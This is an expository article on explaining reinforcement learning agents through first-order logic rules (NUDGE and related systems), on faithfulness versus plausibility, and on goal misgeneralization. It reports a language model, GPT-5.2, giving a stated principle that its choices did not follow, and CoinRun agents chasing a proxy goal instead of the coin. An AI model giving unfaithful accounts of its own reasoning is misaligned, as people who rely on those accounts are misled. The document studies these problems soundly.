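# Explaining reinforcement learning agents in first-order logic and natural language: what the explanations reveal and how faithful they are

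## What would a faithful explanation of an agent's decision be?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which a training algorithm uses to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In many current systems, a neural network picks the actions, and inspecting the network reveals only a great many numerical weights. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to tell people why such agents act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers from this field. Some methods express the reason for an action as a logical rule about objects, and others express it as a sentence in ordinary English. Both kinds of explanation can be easy to read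 but wrong about what happened inside the agent.

### A small game

GetOut is a simple video game in which a figure must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding a moving enemy. The figure can move left, move right, jump or stay idle. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) uses the game to test NUDGE, a system whose agents decide by logical rules.

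The state describes the situation at one moment. The agent picks an action, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less. If r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Delfosse and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. An agent can therefore learn to fetch a key even though it earns no reward until it reaches the door.

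The policy is the function that maps a state to a probability for each action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while under a stochastic policy the agent draws its action at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that in some state the policy gives right 0.70, jump 0.20, left 0.06 and idle 0.04, and the agent draws jump. The enemy's position may well explain why jump had a probability of 0.20 rather than 0.01, but not why this draw produced jump, which was a matter of chance. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) models a stochastic policy as a deterministic function with a private random seed as an extra input, so the full cause of a sampled action includes the seed. Anyone who explains "the action" should therefore specify whether they mean the probabilities or the draw.

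### Pixels, objects and rules

The agent might receive the scene as an image. The maze-playing agents that Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained see a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which comes to 49,152 numbers. No single one of these is the key. An object-centric state describes the scene as a list of objects with properties instead. For one moment of GetOut it might look like this, with invented positions:

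| Object | Type | Horizontal position | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| obj1 | agent | 3 | 0 |
| obj2 | key | 7 | 0 |
| obj3 | door | 10 | 0 |
| obj4 | enemy | 5 | 0 |

Object-detection software can produce such a list from an image, or the game can supply it directly. The list is much easier to talk about than the pixels. It also limits what an explanation can mention, because its designer has already left out the background.

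First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. A constant, such as obj1, names a particular thing, and a variable, such as X, stands for any object. A predicate is a property or relation, such as closeby, and applying it to constants gives a fact, such as closeby(obj1, obj4). Facts are either true or false in textbook logic, but NUDGE uses a valuation function to compute how true a fact is, from 0 to 1. For closeby, the function uses the distance between the two objects. Tying a predicate to something measurable is called concept grounding. It determines what "close" means for this agent, which may differ from what a reader means by it.

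An action rule has an action as its conclusion and predicates as its conditions. One of the rules for GetOut has this form:

`right(X) :- type(X, agent), type(Y, key), ¬has_key(X), on_right(Y, X)`

The sign `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and `¬` means "not", so the rule supports going right if X is the agent, Y is a key, the agent does not have the key, and the key is to its right. In the table above, all four conditions hold when X is obj1 and Y is obj2, provided the agent has not yet picked up the key. The rule fails when Y is obj3, because obj3 is a door. Because X and Y are variables, the same rule works in a level with different objects in different places. A NUDGE agent has several such weighted rules and uses differentiable logical reasoning to turn them into action probabilities.

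### Readable, convincing, faithful

The explanation "The agent went right because it had no key and the key was on its right" could be given in three quite different situations.

The rule may be all or part of the policy, in which case the computer evaluates the rule's conditions to choose an action. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a policy in some readable form, 12 of them in the form of rules. Alternatively, the rule may come from a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree or a rule set that a researcher has fitted to imitate the opaque network that chooses the actions. The surrogate's fidelity is how often it picks the same action as the network. Saulières lists 34 works of this kind, only two of which use rules. Finally, the rule may be a rationale, a sentence that a person or a language model wrote after looking at the state and the action. A rationale plays no part in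 choosing the action, so a reader needs separate evidence that it is related to the policy.

The wording is the same in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one applies. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations for systems that process language. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. A text generator trained on explanations written by humans will tend to produce plausible text, but this training doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's reasoning.

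People may also work better with explanations that are not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text, choosing random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

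They are just as wary of the label "inherently interpretable", which in their view has to be verified. Attention weights, which show how strongly a language network draws on each word, once had that reputation but lost much of it after testing. So a policy made of rules needs verifying too. They also expect any explanation simpler than the full model to be imperfectly faithful, since simplifying loses information, so they want faithfulness judged by degree instead of as yes or no.

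Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the word "faithfulness" leaves open what should be measured. If an explanation picks out a few input features as the reason for an output, one reader may take it to mean that the output depends on those features, and another that those features are enough to produce it. The paper shows that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Someone therefore has to specify what an explanation means before anyone can test it.

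### Prediction, dependence, computation

For agents it is useful to separate three assertions, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest is **prediction**, which requires that someone who knows the explanation can foresee what the agent does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In one example of an unfaithful explanation, the language model GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving it into four women. It chose not to swerve, and gave as its principle that one should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though a reader who believed the principle would have predicted that it wouldn't.

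**Dependence** is a stronger requirement: changing the stated reason must change the action, or at least its probability. In GetOut, one could test this by state editing, which means moving the key to the agent's left, leaving everything else unchanged and running the policy again. **Computation** is the strongest of the three. It requires the steps in the explanation to be the steps the policy carried out, such as checking for the key, comparing two positions and then choosing an action.

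An explanation can predict an agent's actions correctly without identifying what they depend on. Suppose that in every training level of GetOut a lamp hangs directly above the key, and that the agent has learned to walk towards the lamp. The explanation "It goes right because the key is on its right" then predicts the agent's movements towards the key perfectly in ordinary levels. If the key is moved to the left and the lamp stays where it was, the agent still goes right, so the explanation is false. Watching more ordinary levels could not have exposed the error, because the key and the lamp are always in the same direction there.

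This has happened with real agents in CoinRun, another simple video game, where the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. Anyone watching would have said that the agents were going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication, and a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how misleading a score can be. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

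Ruling out the coin does not establish what the agents did respond to. They might have been running right or heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to decide that they were running right. They also found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The same explanation can therefore be true of one agent and false of another trained on nearly identical levels.

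The evidence suggests that guesses about which of two paired features an agent has learned are unreliable. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young trained agents to reach objects with a fixed colour and shape, then tested them on pairs of other objects. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Both studies used neural networks that learned from pixels in mazes.

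An agent may have two sufficient grounds for going right, such as two rules that both apply. If either is removed, it still goes right, but if both are removed, it does something else. So if changing one feature doesn't change the action, the action didn't depend on that feature alone, but the feature may still have played a part.

An explanation can be right about what a decision depends on and still be wrong about how the agent computes it. For example, one program for GetOut might check whether the agent has the key and then apply a rule for the key or a rule for the door, while another looks up the complete state in an enormous table and reads off an action. If the table is filled in correctly, both programs respond identically to every possible edit of the state, yet a step-by-step explanation that fits the first is false of the second. This contradicts an assumption that Jacovi and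 Goldberg found in much of the work on faithfulness, that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Evidence about the steps has to come from inside the model. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that reason in words before deciding whether to intervene, therefore separately analyzes whether the decision depends on the content of the written reasoning and whether the stated type of reason matches the type represented inside the network.

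### Cause, training history and purpose

The question "Why did the agent jump?" also has more than one kind of answer. One is that an enemy came close, and the policy responds to that. Another is that jumping near enemies led to higher returns in training, so the training algorithm strengthened the habit. A third is that the agent jumped to avoid the enemy. People switch between these answers without noticing, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

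The philosopher Fred Dretske called the first two triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause is the event that sets off the effect, and a structuring cause is whatever made the system respond to that trigger in that way. In an example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004), moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. For a trained agent, the state is the triggering cause and training is the structuring cause.

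Dretske used structuring causes to try to show how beliefs can explain behaviour. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objected that ordinary reasons are not facts about someone's learning history. If you became convinced that a person had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what they did by their reasons. The thought experiment applies rather well to agents, whether or not it succeeds for people. A programmer could write the rule "jump if an enemy is close" by hand, with the same weight that training would have given it. The resulting agent would have no training history, but it would jump in the same states as the trained agent and by the same computation.

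An agent's training history is also a poor guide to what it now pursues. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which discusses a common family of training methods called policy gradients, argues that selecting for reward equally selects for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training levels, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. The CoinRun agents, for example, had been rewarded for collecting coins but still ran past the coin.

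Ward and colleagues offer a separate test for purpose. An agent intended an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway. For agents whose preferences nobody can inspect, they check whether behaviour changes once the outcome is guaranteed. The original CoinRun agent carried on to the end of the level even when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so by this test getting the coin was not its purpose, or at least not a sufficient one. An agent trained with coins in varied places does change course, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin.

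The same test applies to "it jumped to avoid the enemy". Suppose the agent's policy contains the rule that NUDGE found for GetOut, which supports jumping when an enemy is close, and a glass wall stops the enemy from reaching the agent. The predicate closeby measures only distance, so the rule still applies and the agent may well jump. Avoiding enemies is a good explanation of why training favoured the rule, but it is not one of the rule's conditions. Delfosse and colleagues added the purposes themselves. They state that they gave the actions descriptive names, such as "right, to key", for clarity, and they put "to avoid the enemy" in brackets after their reading of the jump rule.

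Labels of this kind can become wrong even if nothing in the agent changes. In 3Fishes, another of their games, the agent has to eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one. One of the published rules for the game is labelled "down to dodge" and another "up to eat", but both have exactly the same conditions, that the other fish is bigger than the agent and to its left.

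## How do first-order rules choose an action and explain it?

A NUDGE agent chooses actions using only its rules' conditions and the weights it learned in training, so the labels on the rules don't affect what it does. The method combines earlier work on describing an agent's world in terms of objects and relations with earlier work on learning logical rules by gradient descent, which is also how neural networks are trained.

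### From relations to learned rules

Relational reinforcement learning dates from 2001. Its agents described states and actions in first-order logic and learned by trial and error, without knowing in advance what their actions would do. They were often tested in the blocks world, where an agent moves labelled blocks between piles. A rule about "a block with nothing on top" applies to any number of blocks, unlike a table of particular arrangements. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, credit these early systems with readable rules that carried over to new problems, but only on simple tasks. Symbolic learning scaled badly, and its yes-or-no operations did not suit the training methods of neural networks.

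Inductive logic programming, a separate field, finds rules from examples. In an example from *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017), a program starts with facts about which number is zero and which number follows which, along with a list of even numbers and a list of odd ones. It must find rules that yield all the even numbers and none of the odd ones. One solution is that zero is even, and that a number is even if it comes two after an even number. The program has no relation for "two after", so it has to invent one. According to the paper, the field's main weakness is that mislabeled examples keep a traditional program from finding the intended rule.

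Their remedy, differentiable inductive logic programming, generates many candidate rules from templates that fix each rule's form, such as how many variables it may contain. Older programs switch each candidate on or off, but Evans and Grefenstette gave each one a weight between 0 and 1 and let facts be partly true. A small change in a weight then makes a small change in the conclusions, so gradient descent can find good rules by repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The system still performed reasonably well with up to 20% of its training labels wrong. However, it needed so much memory that Evans and Grefenstette had to limit it to predicates with at most two arguments.

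Jiang and Luo put a rule learner of this kind in charge of an agent. An agent has no correct answers to learn from, only rewards, so they trained the weights with a policy gradient, which makes actions that turned out well more probable. In one task, the agent had to stack four blocks that start out side by side on the floor. Its learned policy ends in this rule, with the weight in front:

`0.903: move(X, Y) :- pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y)`

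The agent invented pred3 and pred4, so a reader has to work out their meanings from the rules that define them. The predicate pred3 is true of the top block in a pile at least two blocks high, and pred4 is true of a block that stands alone on the floor. The agent therefore moves lone blocks onto an existing pile. Another invented predicate, pred1, has no meaningful interpretation, according to Jiang and Luo.

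Reading the rule also shows that it supports no move at the start of the task, when there is no pile. The agent therefore picks its first move at random from 25 moves, 12 of which put one block on another, and no rule explains the choice. The agent's average return was 0.910, while the best possible policy gets 0.940. The random opening probably accounts for most of the difference, because it wastes about one move on average and each wasted move carries a penalty of 0.02.

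Rules about relations carried over well to larger problems. A rule-based agent trained to unstack four blocks scored 0.868 on seven, close to the optimum of 0.880. A small neural network did perfectly on the training pile but scored −0.980 on seven blocks, no better than random moves. The network was trained on only one starting arrangement, though, which did little to make it learn anything more general than one sequence of moves. In a grid task with a wind that sometimes pushed the agent downwards, the network did better than the rules from all three new starting points, for instance 0.836 against 0.726 from the top left corner.

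Logical neural networks are a variant whose units compute "and", "or" and "not". Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, trained one on text games in which the player walks through connected rooms to find a coin. Software turns the room descriptions into 26 logical values, such as whether there is an exit to the north and whether the player has already gone that way. Rewards determine how strongly each value is connected to the "and" units, whose outputs feed an "or" unit. Keeping only the strong connections gives readable rules. One rule supports going in a direction if there is an exit that way and the player has neither been there nor come from there. If the player has already been everywhere, it supports going back.

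After 100 rounds of training, this agent averaged a reward of 0.95 on unseen hard games. An ordinary network given the same 26 logical values had reached only 0.19 by then, but it reached 0.97 after 2,000 rounds. A network that read the text itself was still at 0.04. So the facts the designers supplied seem to have made most of the difference to the final reward, while the logical units mainly sped up learning.

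*Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) puts weights on predicates instead of on whole rules. Baugh, Dickens and Russo train a neural model called neural DNF-MT, then translate it directly into an ordinary or probabilistic logic program. *ANDRE* (2026) describes a method that needs no templates because it learns whether to include, negate or leave out each predicate in a rule's conditions. It learns from labelled examples, not from rewards.

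### From a scene to the value of a rule

NUDGE assigns weights to whole rules, which it builds only from predicates that the designers have named. At the moment of GetOut described earlier, the agent is at position 3, the enemy at 5, the key at 7 and the door at 10. A perception step turns this list of objects into facts, each with a value from 0 to 1. The values below and the results computed from them are invented.

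| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| type(obj1, agent) | 1.00 |
| type(obj2, key) | 0.95 |
| type(obj4, enemy) | 1.00 |
| ¬has_key(obj1) | 1.00 |
| on_right(obj2, obj1) | 0.90 |
| closeby(obj1, obj4) | 0.20 |

In the code repository for *NUDGE*, the valuation functions are simple Python code that a programmer writes for each game, although such functions can also be learned from data. The object detector can add uncertainty too, and here it identifies obj2 as a key with only 95% confidence. The GetOut rules use separate predicates for having the key and not having it, each with its own value. Facts about actions, such as right(agent), start at 0.

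The next step is forward reasoning, which starts from known facts and applies rules to derive new ones, in this case facts about actions. For the rule that sends the agent right towards the key, NUDGE tries every way of putting objects in place of the variables and multiplies the values of the conditions. With the agent as X and the key as Y, the result is

1.00 × 0.95 × 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.855.

With the door as Y, the result is 0. Multiplication acts as "and" because a single condition near 0 brings the whole product close to 0.

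NUDGE then has to combine the results for the different substitutions. The obvious choice would be to keep the largest, but then training could learn nothing from the others. NUDGE instead uses a smooth approximation to the maximum called log-sum-exp:

softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = s · log(exp(x₁/s) + … + exp(xₙ/s)),

where s is a small positive number. For the values 0.8 and 0.5, with s = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.805. For 0.8 and 0.8 it gives 0.869, so two equally good grounds count for slightly more than one. The smaller s is, the closer the result comes to the plain maximum, and the rest of this example treats the two as equal.

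In one GetOut example from Delfosse and colleagues, a policy has five slots to fill from ten candidate rules. Each slot has one weight per candidate, and its ten weights add up to 1. NUDGE multiplies the candidates' values by these weights, adds up the results for each action fact and merges the five slots with log-sum-exp. In the published GetOut policy, the jump rule has a weight of 0.574 and the rule for going right to the key has 0.291. These weights are shares of a slot and don't measure how often a rule applies or how confident anyone should be that it is a good rule. The other 71% of the weight in the key rule's slot lies on other candidates, and the printed list doesn't show how that share is divided.

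For simplicity, suppose that each slot puts all its weight on one rule. The rule for going right to the key keeps its value of 0.855. The jump rule, which requires an agent, an enemy and a short distance between them, has a value of 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.20. The rules for going left have a value of 0, because the key is on the other side and the agent can't use the door yet. The published policy has no rule for staying idle.

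### From rule values to an action

An action can have several rules. GetOut has one for going right to the key and another for going right to the door, and NUDGE applies log-sum-exp once more to get a single value for the action. The door rule contributes nothing while the agent has no key, so "right" stays at 0.855. Finally, a function called softmax turns the values into probabilities. It raises e, which is about 2.718, to the power of each value and divides by the total:

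p(right) = e^0.855 / (e^0.855 + e^0.2 + e^0 + e^0) = 2.351 / 5.573 ≈ 0.42.

The table compares the result with that of a different formula, which Jiang and Luo used for their agents.

| Action | Value from the rules | Probability with NUDGE's softmax | Probability with Jiang and Luo's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.855 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| jump | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| left | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
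| idle | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

With the softmax, "right" is the most likely action, but its probability is below 50%. "Left" and "idle" get 18% each although no rule supports them, because a score of 0 still gives a weight of e^0 = 1. More than a third of the time, an agent in a state like this would take an action that no rule supports. If it went left, the accurate explanation would be that the softmax gives every action some probability and "left" was sampled by chance.

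This would happen with any numbers, because rule values lie between 0 and 1. With four actions, even a perfectly supported one can get at most e/(e + 3), or about 48%. Weights below 1 flatten the probabilities further. With the published weights of 0.291 and 0.574, "right" would fall to 29% and "jump" would rise to 25%, if the remaining weight adds nothing. An agent that always took its most likely action would avoid the problem. Dividing the values by a small constant before the softmax would also help, and a constant of 0.1 would give "right" 99.8%, but the paper's formula has no such constant. During training, the agents also made some moves completely at random, at a rate that fell over time but never below 2%.

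If the values sum to at least 1, Jiang and Luo divide each value by the sum to get the action probabilities. If the sum is less than 1, they keep the values and split the difference between the sum and 1 equally among all actions. In the example the sum is 1.055, so actions that no rule supports get zero probability. When no rule applies, as at the start of the stacking task, the agent chooses an action at random.

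They chose this formula partly to keep the rules readable. If the agent always divided the action values by their sum, it could do well with low weights as long as the best action's value stayed far enough above the others. In their experience, this produced "tricky" policies. With their formula, low values reduce the agent's reward because the remaining probability goes to random moves. Training therefore pushes the weights of useful rules towards 1, and most of the weights in the stacking policy are above 0.9. How well the rules describe the agent's behaviour therefore depends partly on this formula, which the rules don't include.

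### Finding the rules and their weights

Methods that use templates generate every rule of a given form, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. NUDGE considers far fewer, because it has the help of a neural network that can already play the game. The search starts from a bare rule for each action, such as

`jump(agent) :- type(X, agent), type(Y, enemy)`

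and adds one condition at a time from a short list that the designers allow. For GetOut, the list contains being close by, being on the left or right, and having or not having the key, besides the types of objects. Only the extensions with the best scores go on to the next round.

A rule scores well if an agent with only that rule would act much like the network. In each recorded state, NUDGE multiplies the two agents' probabilities action by action and adds up the products. It sums these results over all the states and divides by N, a measure of how often the rule's conditions hold:

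score(R) = (1/N) · Σ π_network(s) · π_R(s),

where the sum runs over the recorded states s and the dot stands for the action-by-action product.

An invented example shows the effect of the division. In one state the enemy is near (closeby is 0.9), and the network gives jump 0.8 and right 0.2. In another the enemy is far away (closeby is 0.1), and the network gives jump 0.1 and right 0.9. Before the division, the bare jump rule and the same rule with closeby added score almost the same, 0.620 and 0.643. The bare rule's conditions hold fully in both states, so its N is 2, while the longer rule's N is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Dividing by N gives 0.31 for the bare rule and 0.64 for the longer one.

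Delfosse and colleagues included N to stop simple rules from scoring too high. Taken literally, however, the formula gives a very high score to a rule whose conditions almost never hold, because its N is close to 0, even though the rule hardly ever affects the agent. Also, if the network never takes some action, all the rules for that action get the same score, and the search chooses among them at random.

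The network's behaviour determines only which rules become candidates. NUDGE then gives these rules random weights, which it trains on the game's rewards. The finished rules are therefore the policy of a new agent, not a surrogate for the network.

For this training, NUDGE uses an actor-critic method. The actor is the logical policy, and the critic is a neural network that estimates what return to expect from a state. After each step, the algorithm computes

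δ = r + γ·v(s′) − v(s),

where r is the reward, γ the discount from earlier, and v(s) and v(s′) the critic's estimates before and after the step. If the estimate goes from 2 to 3 and there is no reward, δ is 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. The action turned out better than the critic expected, so the algorithm shifts the rule weights in the direction that makes it more probable. The update adds δ∇ ln π to the weights, where ∇ ln π is the direction in which the logarithm of the action's probability rises fastest. A negative δ moves the weights the other way. The algorithm uses the same δ to correct the critic.

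In GetOut, each slot's weight became more concentrated during training, and redundant rules ended up with low weights, so a person can delete them. The critic is not used after training, but it partly explains why a rule received its weight, and it is as hard to read as the network that guided the search.

### Reading an explanation from gradients

The list of rules covers every state. To explain an action in one state, Delfosse and colleagues use gradient attribution. They score each fact's relevance by the gradient, which is how fast the action's value would rise if the fact became slightly more true. They can compute this gradient because every step from facts to action values is smooth.

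In the invented state, the gradient for each condition of the rule is the product of the other three conditions' values. It is 0.95 for the key being on the right, 0.90 for obj2 being a key, and 0.855 each for not having the key and for obj1 being the agent. Facts about the enemy and the door get 0 because the rule doesn't mention them. In the state that Delfosse and colleagues present, the agent went right, and two of the facts with large gradients were that it had no key and that the key was on its right. From the large gradients, they explain that the agent decides to go right for these two reasons.

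This explanation has a much better claim to faithfulness than a sentence someone made up after watching the agent, because the computer did evaluate those two conditions. Gradients are an odd measure of importance, though, because in a product the condition with the lowest value has the largest gradient. In the example, the condition that the key is on the right scores highest because it is the least certain of the four. For the jump rule, the gradient for closeby is 1.00 even though the enemy is far away and the rule has a value of only 0.20. The attribution therefore measures how sensitive the action is to a fact, and a fact can have a high score while contributing little. Multiplying each gradient by the fact's own value would give all four conditions for going right the same score, 0.855, which seems reasonable for a rule that needs all of them.

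The attribution also leaves out the competing actions, because Delfosse and colleagues take the gradient before the softmax. In the example, suppose we move the enemy next to the agent, which raises closeby from 0.20 to 1.00. The value of "right" stays at 0.855, but its probability falls from 42% to 33%, and "jump" becomes the most likely action at 38%. So the explanation omits the distance to the enemy, even though that distance helped make "right" the most likely action in the original state.

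Delfosse and colleagues applied the same gradient method to a neural agent in the same state. The highest-scoring inputs were the key's horizontal position (1.22), the key's horizontal velocity (1.21), the enemy's vertical velocity (1.10) and the door's horizontal position (0.77). They point out that the agent's own horizontal position should also have scored near the top, and that the key's velocity is irrelevant. They conclude that NUDGE gives better explanations than neural agents.

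The comparison covers a single state, and the two agents' scores refer to different kinds of input. The network's scores are for coordinates and velocities, while NUDGE's are for the truth of predefined relations. A designer had already given NUDGE the relation that the key is to the right of the agent, so its attribution was almost certain to look sensible. More importantly, the neural agent's attribution may accurately describe a badly built policy. If the network does respond to the key's velocity, the strange explanation is faithful, and judging it by what a person would expect measures its plausibility instead.

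The high score for the key's velocity could also come from untrained weights. If the key never moves, this input is always 0, so gradient training can't change the weights that multiply it. They would keep their random starting values, and the gradient could be large even though the input has never affected any action. Running the network again with a nonzero velocity would show whether its output changes, but that change might have nothing to do with how the agent behaves in the ordinary game.

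### Returns and a rule edit

Good explanations would be of little use if the agent played badly, so the scores matter too. The table gives average returns for random play, NUDGE, and an agent with NUDGE's rules but every weight set to 1. The number after ± is the standard deviation.

| Game | NUDGE | NUDGE's rules, all weights 1 | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut | 17.86 ± 2.86 | 11.59 ± 4.29 | −22.5 ± 0.41 |
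| 3Fishes | 0.05 ± 0.27 | −0.24 ± 0.29 | −0.73 ± 0.05 |
| Loot | 5.66 ± 0.59 | 0.51 ± 0.74 | 0.57 ± 0.39 |

In Loot, the agent has to collect keys and open the chests of the same colour. The unweighted rules do no better than random play, and the weighted ones do about ten times as well. An English translation that left out the weights would be the same for both agents, so a reader couldn't tell which one would play well.

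Delfosse and colleagues compared NUDGE with neural agents that also received lists of objects instead of pixels and were trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. NUDGE scored higher in 3Fishes, got steadier results in GetOut and learned faster in Loot. The guided search was important for these results. Agents that accepted every generated rule did worse than both NUDGE and the neural agents, despite having 30 rules in 3Fishes and 40 in Loot, compared with 6 and 8 in the smallest NUDGE policies. NUDGE also played two Atari games with rules supplied by an expert. It scored 21.4 in Freeway, against 25.8 for a neural agent, and 6,259 in Asterix, against 124.5. The neural agent in Asterix is a weak baseline, however, since random play scores 235.

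Delfosse and colleagues then changed the games without retraining the agents. In GetOut+, which has a larger world and five enemies, NUDGE's return fell to 3.60, but the neural agent's was −20.88, close to random play. In a version of Loot with different colours, NUDGE got 5.63, almost the same as before, and the neural agent got 0.83. NUDGE's return probably held steady because none of the published rules for Loot has colour as a condition. New colours would matter only if they affected whether the agent counts as having the right key. Both agents were tested on the same changes and neither was given any help, so this is fairly good evidence that the rules generalize better in these games. In Loot-hard, where the agent must also reach an exit, the gap was small: 9.2 ± 2.0 for NUDGE and 8.4 ± 3.2 for the neural agent.

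In 3Fishes-C, all the fish are the same size, and the agent should eat green ones and dodge red ones. Delfosse and colleagues adapted NUDGE to this version by replacing its predicate for being bigger with one for having the same colour, without retraining. The edited agent scored 3.26, compared with −0.37 for the unedited neural agent and −0.64 for random play.

Making this edit requires some understanding of the rules. In the published rules for 3Fishes, some conditions require the agent to be bigger than the other fish, and others require the other fish to be bigger than the agent. "Same colour" means the same in both directions, so replacing both conditions with it would give the agent the same reason to eat a green fish as to dodge it. Whoever makes the change has to decide what the dodging rules should now require.

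The result shows that a person can read the policy, change a condition in it and end up with an agent that plays the new game well. A neural network has no such condition to edit, and Delfosse and colleagues are right to count that as an advantage of NUDGE. But the scores don't show that neural agents are worse at adapting, because a person edited the NUDGE agent to follow the new rule and left the neural agent with the old one. The scores also don't show how much the edit helped, because the comparison doesn't include an unedited NUDGE agent in 3Fishes-C. This matters because, as Delfosse and colleagues note, a small red fish is easier to dodge than a big one. A fairer comparison would use a neural agent with a similar edit to its inputs, so that red fish appear to it as big and green fish as small.

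## What can be wrong with an explanation when the rules are the policy?

One can argue that explanations of a rule-based agent must be faithful because they quote the rules that the computer evaluates to choose an action, and so describe the computation.

The argument holds for the complete policy, which includes the weights, the valuation functions and the softmax. But people usually read something shorter, such as "the agent went right because it was left of a ladder". That explanation is true of the game only if the object detector found the ladder, "left of" means roughly what a reader takes it to mean, and the rules controlled the action. Adding "to reach the top" also attributes a purpose to the agent, which needs its own evidence. The explanation can be wrong in any of these ways even if the computer applies the rules without error.

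### Objects missing from the list

The rules take a list of objects as input, so they depend on whatever produced the list. In an example from Delfosse and colleagues, the detector assigns a probability of 0.8 to one object being the agent and 0.6 to another being an enemy, and the closeby predicate has a value of 0.3. The jump rule multiplies these to get 0.144, but would get 0.3 if the detector were certain and correct about both objects. Someone who attributed the low value to the enemy's distance would miss that the detector's uncertainty had reduced it by about half.

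The detector can also miss an object. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) tested this in *BlendRL* with agents that combine rules with a neural network. They trained the agents normally, then hid each object with a probability between 10% and 50%. Returns dropped considerably. One reason they give is that an agent may leave a decision to its rules when a nearby enemy is hidden.

An explanation of such a decision might be "nothing was around the player." This is faithful, since the computer based its decision on it, but it is false about the game. "The list contained no enemy near the player" would be both faithful and true, and anyone looking for the fault would know to check the detector instead of the rules.

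Most experiments with these agents avoid the problem because they use OCAtari, software that reads objects' positions from an Atari game's memory. The explanations therefore start from almost perfect perception, which a robot with a camera would not have.

### Predicates that don't match their names

For BlendRL, the language model GPT-4o wrote the predicates and the Python code of their valuation functions. The paper's appendix prints some of this code for Kangaroo, a game in which the player climbs ladders to reach its child at the top while monkeys attack. The function for `left_of` checks that the ladder is to the right of the player and also on the same level, a condition the name doesn't suggest.

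The printed function for `close_by` applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, directly to the distance. The result is 0.5 when the two objects coincide and 0.99 at a distance of 5, so the predicate becomes truer as the objects move apart. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to collect six divers, the printed function for `full_divers` gives 1 for six divers but still 0.54 for none. The listing leaves some constants undefined, so it may be a simplified version of what the agents ran. If the agents did run it as printed, "the monkey was close by" would mean nearly the opposite of its usual meaning, and the rules would look the same as if the function were correct.

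Even a correct definition may suit only one game. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, point out that in Kangaroo "left of the ladder" should require being on the same platform, while in Seaquest the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, where the player steers downhill between pairs of flags, what matters is the midpoint between the two flags. GRAIL therefore learns the valuation functions during training. People still supply the list of predicates, and a language model writes the rules. Rößler (2025), in *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, the master's thesis behind GRAIL, prints the rules for Kangaroo, including this one:

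`right_ladder() :- left_of_ladder(player, Ladder)`

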